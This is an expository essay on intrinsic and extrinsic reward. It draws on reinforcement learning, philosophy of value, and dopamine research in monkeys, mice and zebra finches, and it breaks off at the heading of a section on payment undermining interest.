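# Growth as a goal, and intrinsic and extrinsic reward in animals and machines

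## What reward, goal and growth mean

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when someone does a thing for its own sake, and extrinsic when someone does it to get something else. A child who works at a puzzle because it is fun is intrinsically motivated. If the child does it because a parent has promised sweets, the motivation is extrinsic, and the child has little reason to go on once the sweets run out. In either case the child may get better at puzzles, even without trying to improve.

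This contrast raises two questions. The first is what makes a reward intrinsic, when the child at play also gets something from the puzzle, namely fun. The second is whether growth, meaning an increase in what a system knows, can do or consists of, can be a goal. Some theorists hold that a pupil, a machine or a living cell can have its own growth as its goal, but it is not obvious whether they are describing what the system pursues or only what happens to it. Neuroscientists, psychologists, computer scientists, biologists and philosophers have written about these questions, often using the same words for different things.

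### The reinforcement learning loop

The most exact vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error. Its basic picture is a loop. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward signal. The agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy. The agent adjusts the policy so as to collect as much as possible over the long run, usually with later signals counting for less:

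$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here each *r* is a reward signal, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the total *G* the agent can expect from that state onwards.

Suppose an agent faces a closed puzzle box with a sweet inside. Shaking the box brings out a crumb, which gives a reward signal of 1, but permanently jams the latch. Turning the latch and lifting the lid earn nothing, and then taking out the sweet earns 3. With γ at 0.9, the open box has a value of 3, the unlatched box 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the closed box 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. This is more than the crumb's reward of 1, so the best policy is to turn the latch. With γ at 0.5, going for the sweet is worth only 0.75 from the closed box, so the agent does better to shake it.

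The agent has to discover these values. It might begin with an estimate of zero for every state. The first time it happens to take out the sweet, it raises its estimate for the open box. On a later attempt, it reaches the open box and raises its estimate for the unlatched box, and after that it raises its estimate for the closed box too. Eventually the agent turns the latch readily, although it was never directly rewarded for doing so. Animals show a similar effect, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. A neutral stimulus that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding itself.

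The loop doesn't require a sweet. A designer could set the signal to 3 whenever the agent found out something new about the box, and the agent would learn from that signal by the same procedure. The computer scientist Andrew Barto starts from this point in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) to argue that reinforcement learning can model intrinsic motivation. He traces the common impression that it can't to the usual diagram of the loop, where the reward arrives from the "environment", as if from outside the animal.

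Some of the confusion comes from the word "reward". Much of the reinforcement learning literature uses it for the number a program receives. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, whom Barto quotes, uses it for "objects or events that make us come back for more", and uses "reward signals" for what reward neurons in the brain produce. With this usage, a sweet is a reward, and the neural event that follows it, or the number in a program, is a reward signal. An activity can also be a reward, since a good puzzle brings a child back for more.

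The word "agent" also causes trouble, because Barto uses it for only the component that learns from reward signals, not the whole animal. Everything that component cannot change at will counts as its environment, including the rest of the body and the part of the nervous system that generates the signals. The boundary between agent and environment therefore lies well inside the body.

### What "intrinsic" can mean

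Whether a reward comes from inside or outside the organism, the simplest reading of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", doesn't separate the two kinds cleanly. Every reward signal arises inside the organism, so if the terms describe the signal, every reward is intrinsic. If they describe what triggers the signal, some cases are clear, since a pat on the head comes from outside and a pleasant memory from inside. But a drink of water rewards an animal because of both the water and the thirst. In an experiment by Mollenauer that Barto describes, rats that had learned to run down an alley for food while hungry ran more slowly as soon as they were tested well fed, before they had any chance to find that the food now pleased them less. Curiosity is the standard example of intrinsic motivation, yet an odd object in the outside world usually arouses it.

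Barto stops using the boundary to separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward and comes to regard the difference as one of degree. He still observes that any reward for novelty depends on the agent's own memory and expectations in a way that the sugar in a sweet does not, because whether an event is novel or surprising depends on what the agent already knows.

A better reading looks at whether the payoff can be separated from the activity. The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, quote this definition and warn that a distinction on this basis can be circular. If satisfaction counts as a consequence, the child at play is also after a consequence, and excluding satisfaction requires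 some reason other than that the child is intrinsically motivated.

One way out of the circle is to ask whether anyone could give the reward without the activity. A parent can give sweets to a child who never touched the puzzle, but nobody can give that child the experience of having solved it. The test also shows that it matters little where a reward arises. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain. That reward arises entirely inside the skull, yet it is as separable from lever-pressing as sweets are from a puzzle, because an experimenter can switch on the current while the rat sits still.

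People also confuse the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward with the distinction between ends and means. A reward that is separable from the activity that earns it is extrinsic, even if someone wants it for its own sake. A miser, for example, wants money as an end, but money is still an extrinsic reward for the work of earning it. A pianist who dislikes scales may practise them only to play better. The practice is then a means, even though its payoff is a change in the pianist's own skill rather than a separable prize.

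Philosophers had a version of this problem before psychologists or machine learning researchers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" among the phrases that philosophers use for a single kind of value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that these phrases belong to two different distinctions. One is between things that people value as ends and things that they value as means. The other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some other source. On her account, the opposite of "instrumental" is "final", and the opposite of "intrinsic" is "extrinsic". Langton (2007) reports Korsgaard's view that moral philosophy got into a mess by overlooking the difference.

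A keepsake can have final value without having intrinsic value. In an example from *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), someone values a memento because it connects them to a person they care about. They do not want it as a means to anything, but its value lies in that connection, so an exact copy from a shop would not have it. In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen state the general claim that some final values are not intrinsic, which they find in Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill.

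A defender of the traditional view can reply that the owner really values the connection to the person, and that the memento matters only as a part of it. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* allows for something like this reply by distinguishing things that are themselves the ultimate concern from things that contribute their value to something larger. If the reply works, the memento is a poor example, but it would take more argument to show that every other example fails for the same reason.

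Suppose the puzzle is good for the child only because the child enjoys it. Its goodness then depends on something outside the puzzle, so it is extrinsic. Anyone who assumes that extrinsic goods are always means will conclude that the puzzle is only a means to pleasure, and by the same reasoning almost nothing that people enjoy would count as done for its own sake. Korsgaard blocks this inference by separating the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goods from the distinction between ends and means. The child's enjoyment can then be the condition under which the puzzle is worth doing as an end. She argues that G. E. Moore and Immanuel Kant both kept the two distinctions apart but disagreed about whether anything can be a good end because people take an interest in it. Moore denied that it can, and Korsgaard sides against him.

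All this concerns what things are worth, but what an agent pursues is a separate, factual matter. A final goal, in the sense that matters for machines and animals, is whatever an agent pursues for its own sake, whether good or bad. An agent could have growth as its final goal even if growth were worth nothing, or benefit greatly from growth without ever thinking about it.

The word's meaning has changed further in computer science. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems* (Lieberman, 2020) calls a system's motivation intrinsic when the system works towards its own goals and extrinsic when someone else supplies them. Lieberman therefore counts a reinforcement learning system's reward signal as extrinsic, whereas Barto would first ask what the signal depends on.

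### What "goal" can mean

"Goal" is also ambiguous. It often means a design objective: whatever a system was selected, trained or built to do well. Ants keep a complicated colony running because natural selection gave them the instincts to do so, and no ant needs any idea of a colony. Similarly, a reward function determines what a reinforcement learning agent is trained to do, but the trained agent may or may not pursue reward itself.

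In everyday speech, a goal is more often something that an agent represents and pursues. A child who wants sweets has some idea of sweets, and will look in another cupboard if the jar has moved. It makes sense to ask whether a goal is final or instrumental only if it is of this kind, because the answer depends on what the agent wants it for.

In a weaker sense, a system's goal is whatever its organisation maintains. A human body sweats when too warm and shivers when too cold, which returns its temperature to roughly where it was. The physiologist Walter Cannon named this kind of self-correction homeostasis. An observer can identify this goal from what the body restores after a disturbance, without assuming that anything in the body has a plan.

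Growth can be a goal in one of these senses but not in another. If natural selection made young animals playful because play builds skill, then skill is the design objective of play, even though a playing kitten's own goal is to get the ball of wool.

### From bodily needs to curiosity

The idea of intrinsic motivation developed in opposition to a theory modelled on homeostasis. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull held that all behaviour serves bodily needs. In his theory, a deficit in the tissues produces a drive such as hunger or thirst, and whatever reduces the drive acts as a reward. Anything else an animal seems to like has become appealing through association with food, water, sex or relief from pain.

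Some animals did not behave as drive theory predicted. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without being rewarded with food or water. According to Deci and Ryan (2000), the term "intrinsic motivation" first appeared in Harlow's study, and drive theorists' efforts to explain such behaviour helped give rise to the idea.

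A follower of Hull could answer that exploration had once led these animals to food. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists abandoned this explanation. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much time to associate exploring with food. Also, a stimulus that is rewarding only because it was paired with food stops being rewarding if food no longer follows it, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without food.

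Harlow and his colleagues kept the drive framework and added a "manipulation drive" to the list. Robert White objected in 1959 that such additions would change the concept of a drive beyond recognition. He argued that a monkey with nothing to manipulate has no bodily deficit, and that eating ends in a climax while exploration tends to fade gradually. The most serious problem for the theory was that an animal seeking novelty increases its curiosity, whereas reducing a drive is supposed to be rewarding. White proposed a general urge to deal effectively with the environment, which he called effectance motivation, and held that it fills the time between bodily needs.

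White's proposal does not explain what makes one activity more interesting than another. Daniel Berlyne gave the most detailed answer. He pointed to novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, all of which depend on comparing pieces of information, such as what an animal expects and what it perceives. He thought moderate novelty was the most rewarding. Oudeyer and colleagues find his account convincing and think it avoids the circularity of the usual definition. It does this by describing the properties that attract an animal without mentioning what the animal is acting for.

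A related experiment from 1957 comes closer to growth. William Dember and his colleagues put rats in a runway shaped like a figure eight. The walls of one loop had horizontal stripes, which look much the same to a rat as it runs, and the walls of the other had vertical stripes, which keep changing as the rat goes by. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, while rats that first preferred the vertical stripes rarely switched. When the choice was between horizontal stripes and plain walls, the rats shifted towards the stripes, so the first result was not due to something peculiar about horizontal lines. Dember and Earl proposed that a pattern becomes simpler to an animal as the animal gets used to it, and that animals like things slightly more complex than they are used to. On this theory, a rat in rich enough surroundings would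 keep moving on to more complex things and keep learning, although it would only ever be seeking the next slightly more complex thing.

The same caution applies to a larger claim about reinforcement learning. The researcher Harry Klopf, whose ideas influenced Barto, held that organisms seek a maximum and that keeping steady is secondary. Barto compares looking for a particular website with looking for the best-tasting wine. The first search ends when the site is found, while the second in principle never ends. He concludes that reinforcement learning is essential for producing "growth-oriented systems with open-ended capacities". That may well be true, but an endless search need not involve growth. Once the agent with the puzzle box has compared the crumb with the sweet, it has nothing useful left to learn and will maximise its reward signal by taking the sweet every time. Growth continues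 only where the reward signal or the surroundings make further learning useful.

Three questions help keep these ideas distinct when discussing a particular animal, person or program. The first is where the reward signal arises, which means finding the neurons or line of code that produces it and what it depends on. The second is whether the agent could get the reward without doing the activity and, if so, whether it would still do the activity. The third is whether the system pursues growth or just happens to grow. Answering this requires a case where growth conflicts with the system's other rewards, such as when a child could have sweets at once by leaving a puzzle unsolved, because a system can grow without pursuing growth.

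## Dopamine in rewarded monkeys, freely moving mice and practising songbirds

Dopamine is a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release into regions that help an animal choose and carry out actions, above all the striatum. In a familiar account of reinforcement, when something good follows an action, a dopamine signal makes the animal more likely to repeat it. On this account the reward lies outside the activity, and an animal that seems to act for the sake of acting must be getting some payoff that nobody has noticed. Much of what neuroscientists know about dopamine comes from monkeys that worked for juice. They have since measured it in mice that were given nothing for what they did and in young birds that practised their song alone, and those findings are harder to fit into the account.

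### Juice and the prediction of juice

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. A small light came on, the monkey had to touch a lever, and a drop of fruit juice followed. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired in response to the light and no longer reacted to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired well below their usual rate at the moment the juice would have come.

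A signal that simply marked good things would have gone on following the juice. Schultz and colleagues concluded that the neurons' firing reflects a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward that an animal receives or now expects and the reward that it had predicted. They took the formula from temporal difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed in the early 1980s:

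$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here *r* and γ are the reward signal and discount rate of the reinforcement learning loop, and *V* is the animal's estimate of value. On this theory, dopamine corresponds to δ, the error in the animal's prediction, rather than to *r*.

Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the monkey expects nothing until the light comes on. While the light is on, the monkey holds a single prediction, and after each trial it adds half the error at the juice to that prediction. On the first trial the prediction is 0, so the light gives an error of 0 and the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The prediction rises to 0.5. On the second trial the light gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the juice gives 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

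| Trial | Prediction while the light is on | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The light keeps producing an error because the monkey can't tell when it will appear. Real neurons' responses are also less symmetrical than those in the table. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that neurons have less room to signal a disappointment than a pleasant surprise, because their firing rate can't fall below zero.

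The formula also explains an odd result in conditioning called blocking. A rat learns that a light comes before food. Then the experimenter adds a sound to the light, and food follows as before. The rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food fully and leaves no error to learn from.

The reward in the monkeys' task was extrinsic, because the juice came through a valve that the experimenters could have opened even if the monkey had done nothing. The formula does not require an extrinsic reward, since it takes *r* as given. Schultz and colleagues define reward as the positive value that a creature ascribes to "an object, a behavioral act, or an internal physical state", so a movement or a well-sung note could in principle replace the juice. Even in the monkeys, not every burst depended on food or drink. The neurons also fired when something new made the animal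 turn to look, although for most stimuli this response wore off after a few presentations.

### Reinforcement with no useful outcome

If reinforcement is a signal that follows an act, an experimenter should be able to supply the signal without its usual causes. Olds and Milner had already done this with their lever-pressing rats, decades before the prediction-error theory. *Olds & Milner, 1954*, an account by the science-writing group NeuWrite West, reports that for three hours each press of the lever sent current into the rat's brain, and for the next half hour the lever did nothing. The two researchers compared how much of each period the rats spent pressing. Current in some parts of the brain made the rats press more, in others it made them avoid the lever, and in many it made no difference.

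Olds (1958) reports in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that, once the novelty of the box had worn off, a rat with no current pressed the pedal about five times an hour or less. With current in the best spots in the brain, the rate reached 7,000 an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. When rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal, they put up with far more pain for the brain current than rats that had gone a day without food would for a meal.

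To find out whether the rats were seeking the current or whether it had only set off a kind of compulsion in a small box, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. On the first run of the first day, the rats took over 100 seconds to reach it. On the first runs of the next three days, before they had felt any current that day, they took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. They had evidently learned where the current was available and were going there to get it.

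An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, so these experiments could not isolate dopamine. Optogenetics can, because researchers give a light-sensitive protein to only one type of neuron and then switch those neurons on with a laser. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, used this method on mice wandering about an open box. Each mouse wore a motion sensor, and software sorted its movements into about 35 recurring actions. The team chose one action for each mouse. Whenever the mouse performed it, a laser activated the mouse's dopamine neurons for 600 milliseconds, which released dopamine much as sucrose does in a hungry mouse. Fifteen mice had the light-sensitive protein, and ten controls had only a fluorescent marker.

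After 10 to 15 pulses, the fifteen mice were measurably repeating the chosen action. At first they also did more of whatever resembled it, and more of whatever they had been doing in the few seconds before the pulse. With further repetition they did these other actions less, until the chosen action dominated their behaviour. When the team made a quite different action trigger the laser, the mice began repeating that one and went back to doing the old one at its original rate. Pulses at random moments did not sustain the new habit, even at the same average frequency as before.

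The chosen action brought the mouse no food and did not lead it to any particular place or object. The dopamine pulse came whether or not the action was useful, and it strengthened the action because it came just afterwards. The early spread to neighbouring movements illustrates this, because the mouse had to work out by repetition which of its recent movements had triggered the dopamine.

The enormous rates of pressing may not be due to dopamine alone. Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, let rats poke their noses into a hole to activate their own dopamine neurons with a laser. Some rats got a light and a tone with each laser pulse, while others got the pulse alone. The rats that got the pulse alone poked far less than those with the light and tone, but still more than control rats whose neurons did not respond to the laser, so dopamine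 by itself reinforced the poking. Much of the apparent effect of dopamine may therefore come from the sights and sounds that the animal has learned to connect with it. Even the rats without the light and tone may not have had dopamine entirely on its own, since they could presumably still feel their own movements.

### Wanting without liking

Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, argue that a rat that presses a pedal thousands of times an hour may not be enjoying itself, even though it looks as if it is. In the 1980s they too assumed that dopamine produces pleasure, and they ran an experiment that they expected to confirm this. Rats, like human babies, show on their faces whether they like a taste. Sweetness makes them move their tongues and mouths rhythmically, and bitterness makes them gape. Berridge and Robinson destroyed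 nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains and looked for weaker reactions to sugar.

The rats stopped eating and no longer looked for food, yet their faces reacted to the taste of sugar exactly as before. In a later study, electrodes that raised dopamine levels made rats four times as keen to eat, but the rats showed no more sign of enjoyment. Mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine show the same pattern, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Delight, Desire, and Dread*. People whose dopamine was suppressed wanted less of a drug such as cocaine but rated it as no less pleasant.

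Berridge and Robinson therefore distinguish "liking", the pleasure of having something, from "wanting", the pull of a reward and its cues. They keep the quotation marks because "wanting" in this sense isn't the same as having a plan. A recovering addict may sincerely intend to stay off a drug and still feel drawn to it on seeing a syringe. Berridge and Robinson think pleasure depends on much smaller patches of the brain, which respond to the brain's own opioids. One of these patches in the rat takes up a cubic millimetre. Robinson and Berridge (2024) maintain the same distinction in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on*.

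Edmund Rolls thinks wanting and liking only appear to be separate. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that genes specify certain things as rewards, and that the same specification explains both why an animal works for them and why it feels something when it gets them. He thinks evolution would favour such an economical arrangement. His argument gives good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together in a healthy animal, and Berridge and Robinson agree that they usually do. It is a weaker explanation for the rats without dopamine, whose faces showed pleasure at food they would not seek.

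This matters for intrinsic reward because Ryan and Deci's definition depends on satisfaction. If Berridge and Robinson are right, a burst of dopamine during an activity is evidence that the animal will return to it, but not that the animal enjoys it. The same caution applies to brain imaging of people who solve puzzles with and without pay.

### Mice in an empty arena

The experiments described so far all supplied juice or current. Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) gave mice no reward in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*. They filmed the mice with a depth camera in a dark, featureless arena, while a fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that helps to string movements together. Software divided the behaviour of 14 mice into 37 common movements, such as rearing up, turning or pausing, which typically lasted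 0.4 seconds.

Dopamine rose with nearly every movement. When a mouse ate a chocolate chip that the team had unexpectedly left in the arena, its dopamine rose by about as much as it did during ordinary movements. When dopamine rose more than usual during a particular turn, the mouse made that turn more often over the next several minutes. It was also less predictable for a few seconds, following the turn with unusual movements.

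These were only correlations, so in a second group of mice the team used a laser to trigger a pulse of dopamine whenever a mouse made a certain movement. The pulse was no larger than a natural one. They worked through six target movements in each mouse. The mice came to make the target movements more often, but not their other movements, and continued to do so in later sessions without the laser. Pulses that came only with the fastest versions of a movement made the mouse perform it faster in future. A pulse of natural size neither started a movement nor altered one in progress, so the laser did not produce these changes by pushing the mice into moving.

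Not all the mice learned. Those that did tended to be the ones whose behaviour had most closely followed their own dopamine before the experiment began, which suggests that the laser acted through the process that normally shapes a mouse's behaviour.

Markowitz and colleagues then trained a simulated agent on the recordings, using dopamine as the reward. The agent learned to order its movements in a pattern close to that of the real mice. It matched them best when dopamine both strengthened a choice and briefly made the next choices more random. The team writes that mice put their movements together "as if to maximize dopamine".

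An agent that maximises dopamine reproduces the mice's behaviour, but the mice need not have dopamine as a goal, any more than a child who learns from sweets must be pursuing a chemical in the brain. Nobody rewarded the mice, though exploring a dark box may give a mouse information about its surroundings. The experiment shows that the mechanism Schultz found in monkeys also works without juice. It leaves open why one turn raises dopamine more than another, and so whether the dopamine reflects anything good about the turn.

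### Finches that practise alone

Researchers have a much better idea of what counts as doing well for songbirds. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually by the age of 35 days. He then practises for weeks, starting with babble and ending with a close copy. He needs to hear himself to learn, but no one feeds him for a good attempt. Researchers therefore suspected that the bird's brain compares each attempt with the memorised song and turns the result into a dopamine signal. Area X, a part of the striatum that the bird needs for learning song, receives dopamine from the midbrain.

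Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested this by making adult birds hear mistakes they had not made. While a bird sang, a computer detected one particular syllable and, at random, played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over it, on average 44 per cent of the time. The snippet was as loud as the song and resembled it, and in some birds it was a misplaced piece of the bird's own song. The team recorded from 125 midbrain neurons in 26 birds.

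In 17 of those neurons, firing fell by an average of 75 per cent about a twentieth of a second after the distortion began. When the computer left the syllable alone, the same neurons fired 77 per cent faster than usual at the point in the song where the distortion would have come. The team could confirm that 14 of the 125 neurons led to Area X, and 13 of these 14 showed the effect. The undistorted syllable was what the bird normally sang, and it produced a burst only because the bird had come to expect worse.

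Ten birds heard distortions on two syllables, about half the time on one and about a fifth of the time on the other. Neurons increased their firing by 67 per cent in response to an undistorted version of the first syllable, compared with 22 per cent for the second. A prediction error should show this pattern, because an undistorted syllable is more surprising where distortion is common. But the drops in firing after distorted syllables were about the same size for both.

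To test whether the birds merely disliked the noise, the team played them recordings of their own song, distorted and undistorted, when they were not singing. The neurons fired at about their normal rate for both. Gadagkar and colleagues compare this with a pianist playing an A-sharp, which is neither good nor bad in itself and is a mistake only if the pianist meant to play another note.

The playback test bears on whether a reward can be given without the activity. An experimenter can give juice to an idle monkey, but when experimenters played a silent finch his own song, perfectly sung, his dopamine neurons did not respond to it as a success. In these neurons, at least, the response to a good sound depended on the bird singing it himself.

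All of these birds were adults that already knew their song. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young males from 61 to 100 days of age as they learned theirs, without distorting what the birds heard. They measured dopamine in Area X and tracked 25 syllables across the six birds, taking 124 acoustic measurements of each attempt at a syllable. An attempt counted as good if it was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than his previous 11 attempts had been on average.

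Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts in 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth in all 25. Within blocks of 150 attempts, the team also worked out which change in sound went along with higher dopamine. Over the next several hundred attempts on the same day, the song tended to change in that direction.

Measuring the quality of a bird's attempts by how close they are to his final song is partly circular. If dopamine steers the song, the song will end up wherever high dopamine led it, so attempts close to the final version will have had high dopamine whether or not they were good in any other sense. However, when a young bird was starting to pick up a feature of his tutor's syllable, attempts with that feature had higher dopamine than attempts without it. The signal therefore seems to follow the tutor's song that the bird memorised, and not only his own later habits.

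Kasdin and colleagues say that proving dopamine causes the learning will require switching it on or off for particular syllables in young birds. Evidence from older birds already suggests a causal role. In earlier experiments they cite, researchers stimulated dopamine release in Area X whenever an adult bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* reports that in Bengalese finches, a related species, birds with less dopamine were worse at correcting errors they heard in their own song, though it adds that dopamine may also affect how much effort a bird makes.

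How the bird's brain judges his song is still unknown. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) explains that a learner practising alone gets no reward from its surroundings, so it has to build its own reward function by comparing what it hears with what it wanted to hear. In the formula from the monkey experiments, *r* would then be the match between the bird's song and his memory instead of the juice.

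In the finch, growth in skill appears to be a means of reaching a fixed target, though the signal can resemble a reward for improving because it depends on recent attempts. If a young finch's recent attempts average 0.6 on a scale of quality, an attempt at 0.7 gives an error of 0.1. A month later, when the average is 0.9, the identical sound gives −0.2. The bird learns from these errors, but improvement isn't necessarily his goal. His song settles at about 90 days. After that he has little left to improve and the errors average out, but he keeps singing the same song. An agent of the kind Samuel Gershman has considered, for which prediction errors are themselves the goal, would have reason to leave a finished song for something it could still learn.

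### Other readings of the signal

This interpretation assumes that dopamine signals some kind of prediction error about how well things are going. Many neuroscientists now doubt that this is all it does. Wolff and Saunders list other functions that recent work has proposed for it, including novelty, the speed of learning and the mechanics of movement, none of which requires the signal to reflect value.

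In the prediction-error theory, an animal looks ahead from a light and estimates how much juice will follow. Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival theory in 2022, in which the animal looks back from the juice and works out what tends to come before it. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a light flashes before every drop of juice, but juice follows only one flash in ten. An animal looking ahead would find the light a poor sign of juice, while one looking back would find that the light came first every time. In this retrospective theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. When Tang and colleagues stimulated mice, the actions of the previous few seconds were strengthened. This fits a process that works backwards, but a prediction-error signal can also strengthen earlier actions if the brain keeps a short-lived trace of them.

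Another rival explanation is that dopamine signals an action prediction error. On this account, the brain compares what the animal does with what it usually does in that situation, and dopamine rises when the action is unexpected, whether or not it turns out well. If this signal strengthens whatever the animal has just done, the animal could form habits through repetition alone.

The difference matters most for the mice in the dark. Markowitz and colleagues consider action prediction error a serious possibility for their own data. They also suggest that dopamine might carry out a plan that the brain's movement system has already made, or might reflect the gap between what a mouse expected to sense during a movement and what it sensed. They think it unlikely that the brain treats random fluctuations as rewards, because the mice's behaviour changed over a session in a characteristic way. Their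 data can't show whether dopamine acts as the reward itself or as an error in predicting it. Their simulated agent treats it as reward, but they note that versions with a prediction error also fit. If action prediction errors explain the results, then the mouse's movements reinforce themselves without the brain evaluating them, and calling that an intrinsic reward would be misleading.

The finches are much harder to explain in this way. In the experiment by Gadagkar and colleagues, the computer decided at random whether to distort a syllable. The bird did the same thing in either case, so comparing his action with his usual action would have given the same result. Surprise at the sound doesn't explain the neurons' firing either. When a syllable is distorted about half of the time, the distorted and clean versions are about equally surprising, yet the distorted version lowered the firing and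 the clean one raised it. At least in these neurons, dopamine distinguished better outcomes from worse ones.

Different dopamine neurons may also do different jobs. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* (2023) found neurons in the rat's midbrain that do the opposite of those Schultz recorded, firing more when an expected reward fails to come and less when an unexpected one does come. When their firing increased, the rat also changed its behaviour to go after the next reward. A single formula may therefore not fit all dopamine neurons. The finches' 17 neurons were also a minority of the 125 that the team recorded.

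### Desire as a state of the reward system

Timothy Schroeder, and later Schroeder with Nomy Arpaly, developed a theory on which a finch's wanting to sing well is much the same thing as his brain reinforcing good singing. As Pober (2024) explains it in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, to desire something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward. On this theory, a reward is anything that sets off reinforcement learning. The desire is a lasting fact about how the system is organised, which is why a person still has desires while asleep. Schroeder and Arpaly identify this system with the midbrain dopamine circuit in humans and other mammals.

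The more common view among philosophers is that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn raised a problem for this view with an imaginary man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn the radios on, but it seems wrong to say that he wants them on. Schroeder and Arpaly can say that he has no such desire, because a playing radio has no effect on his reward system.

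Pober mentions a harder version, in which the man's reward system does produce the right signal whenever he turns on a radio, and nothing else changes. The mice in which one movement triggered a laser are close to this case. Schroeder's theory may allow us to say that they did not desire to make the movement. On his theory, when someone desires a thing, the representation of that thing contributes to their reward system's signal. The mice's signal came from a laser, and their own reward system had no part in selecting the movement. They would then have had a reinforced habit without a desire, at least until the movement itself began to trigger dopamine.

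The reward system calculates both the reward an animal is receiving and the reward it expects. Pober's main objection is that Schroeder and Arpaly connect desire with the first rather than the second. Pober imagines Marge, who is sure she will hate frog legs but tries them out of politeness and loves them. If desire depends on what her reward system does when the food arrives, Marge seems to have desired frog legs all along, even while the idea disgusted her. Pober suggests that to desire something is instead to have a reward system that expects it to be rewarding. On this view, Marge starts to desire frog legs only after she has tasted them.

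Schroeder and Arpaly could reply with a distinction they already draw, between desiring a kind of thing for its own sake and desiring a particular thing that happens to be an example of it. Marge may always have desired delicious food without knowing that frog legs were an example. The dispute makes a practical difference to how we judge addiction. An addict's reward system predicts more reward than the drug delivers. For Schroeder and Arpaly this is a faulty prediction and not a desire, so addictive behaviour doesn't stem from what the addict really desires, and the addict is less responsible for it. If Pober is right, the prediction is the desire, and that argument fails.

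Evidence from neuroscience is also a problem for Pober's version. Berridge (2023) argues that desire can separate entirely from prediction, so that an animal desires something it remembers as bad and expects to be bad again. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* holds that desire has to be explained in terms of pleasure, rather than the reverse. The rats without dopamine are a problem for this view, because they still seemed to find sugar pleasant but made no effort to get it.

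These disagreements matter less for the finch than one might expect. His reward system responds when he sings close to the memorised song, and it continually updates a prediction of how well he will do. On both Schroeder's theory and Pober's, this makes singing the song correctly a plausible candidate for something he desires for its own sake. Natural selection may well have produced this system because finches use the song in courtship, but a young bird practising alone does not gain a mate by singing a syllable well.

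The account of reinforcement that began with the monkeys is therefore right that the dopamine signal is distinct from the act it reinforces. An experimenter with a laser can produce either one without the other. But the signal arises inside the animal and need not follow an outcome outside the activity, since in the finch it depends on how well he has just sung.

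## People paid for a puzzle they already enjoyed

People often get money or prizes for things they would have done anyway. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who expected a payment show less interest in the activity afterwards than people who were never paid. They call this the undermining effect. It suggests that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards don't work independently. If they did, payment would add to a person's motivation while it lasted and leave the original interest intact.

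### Soma blocks and certificates

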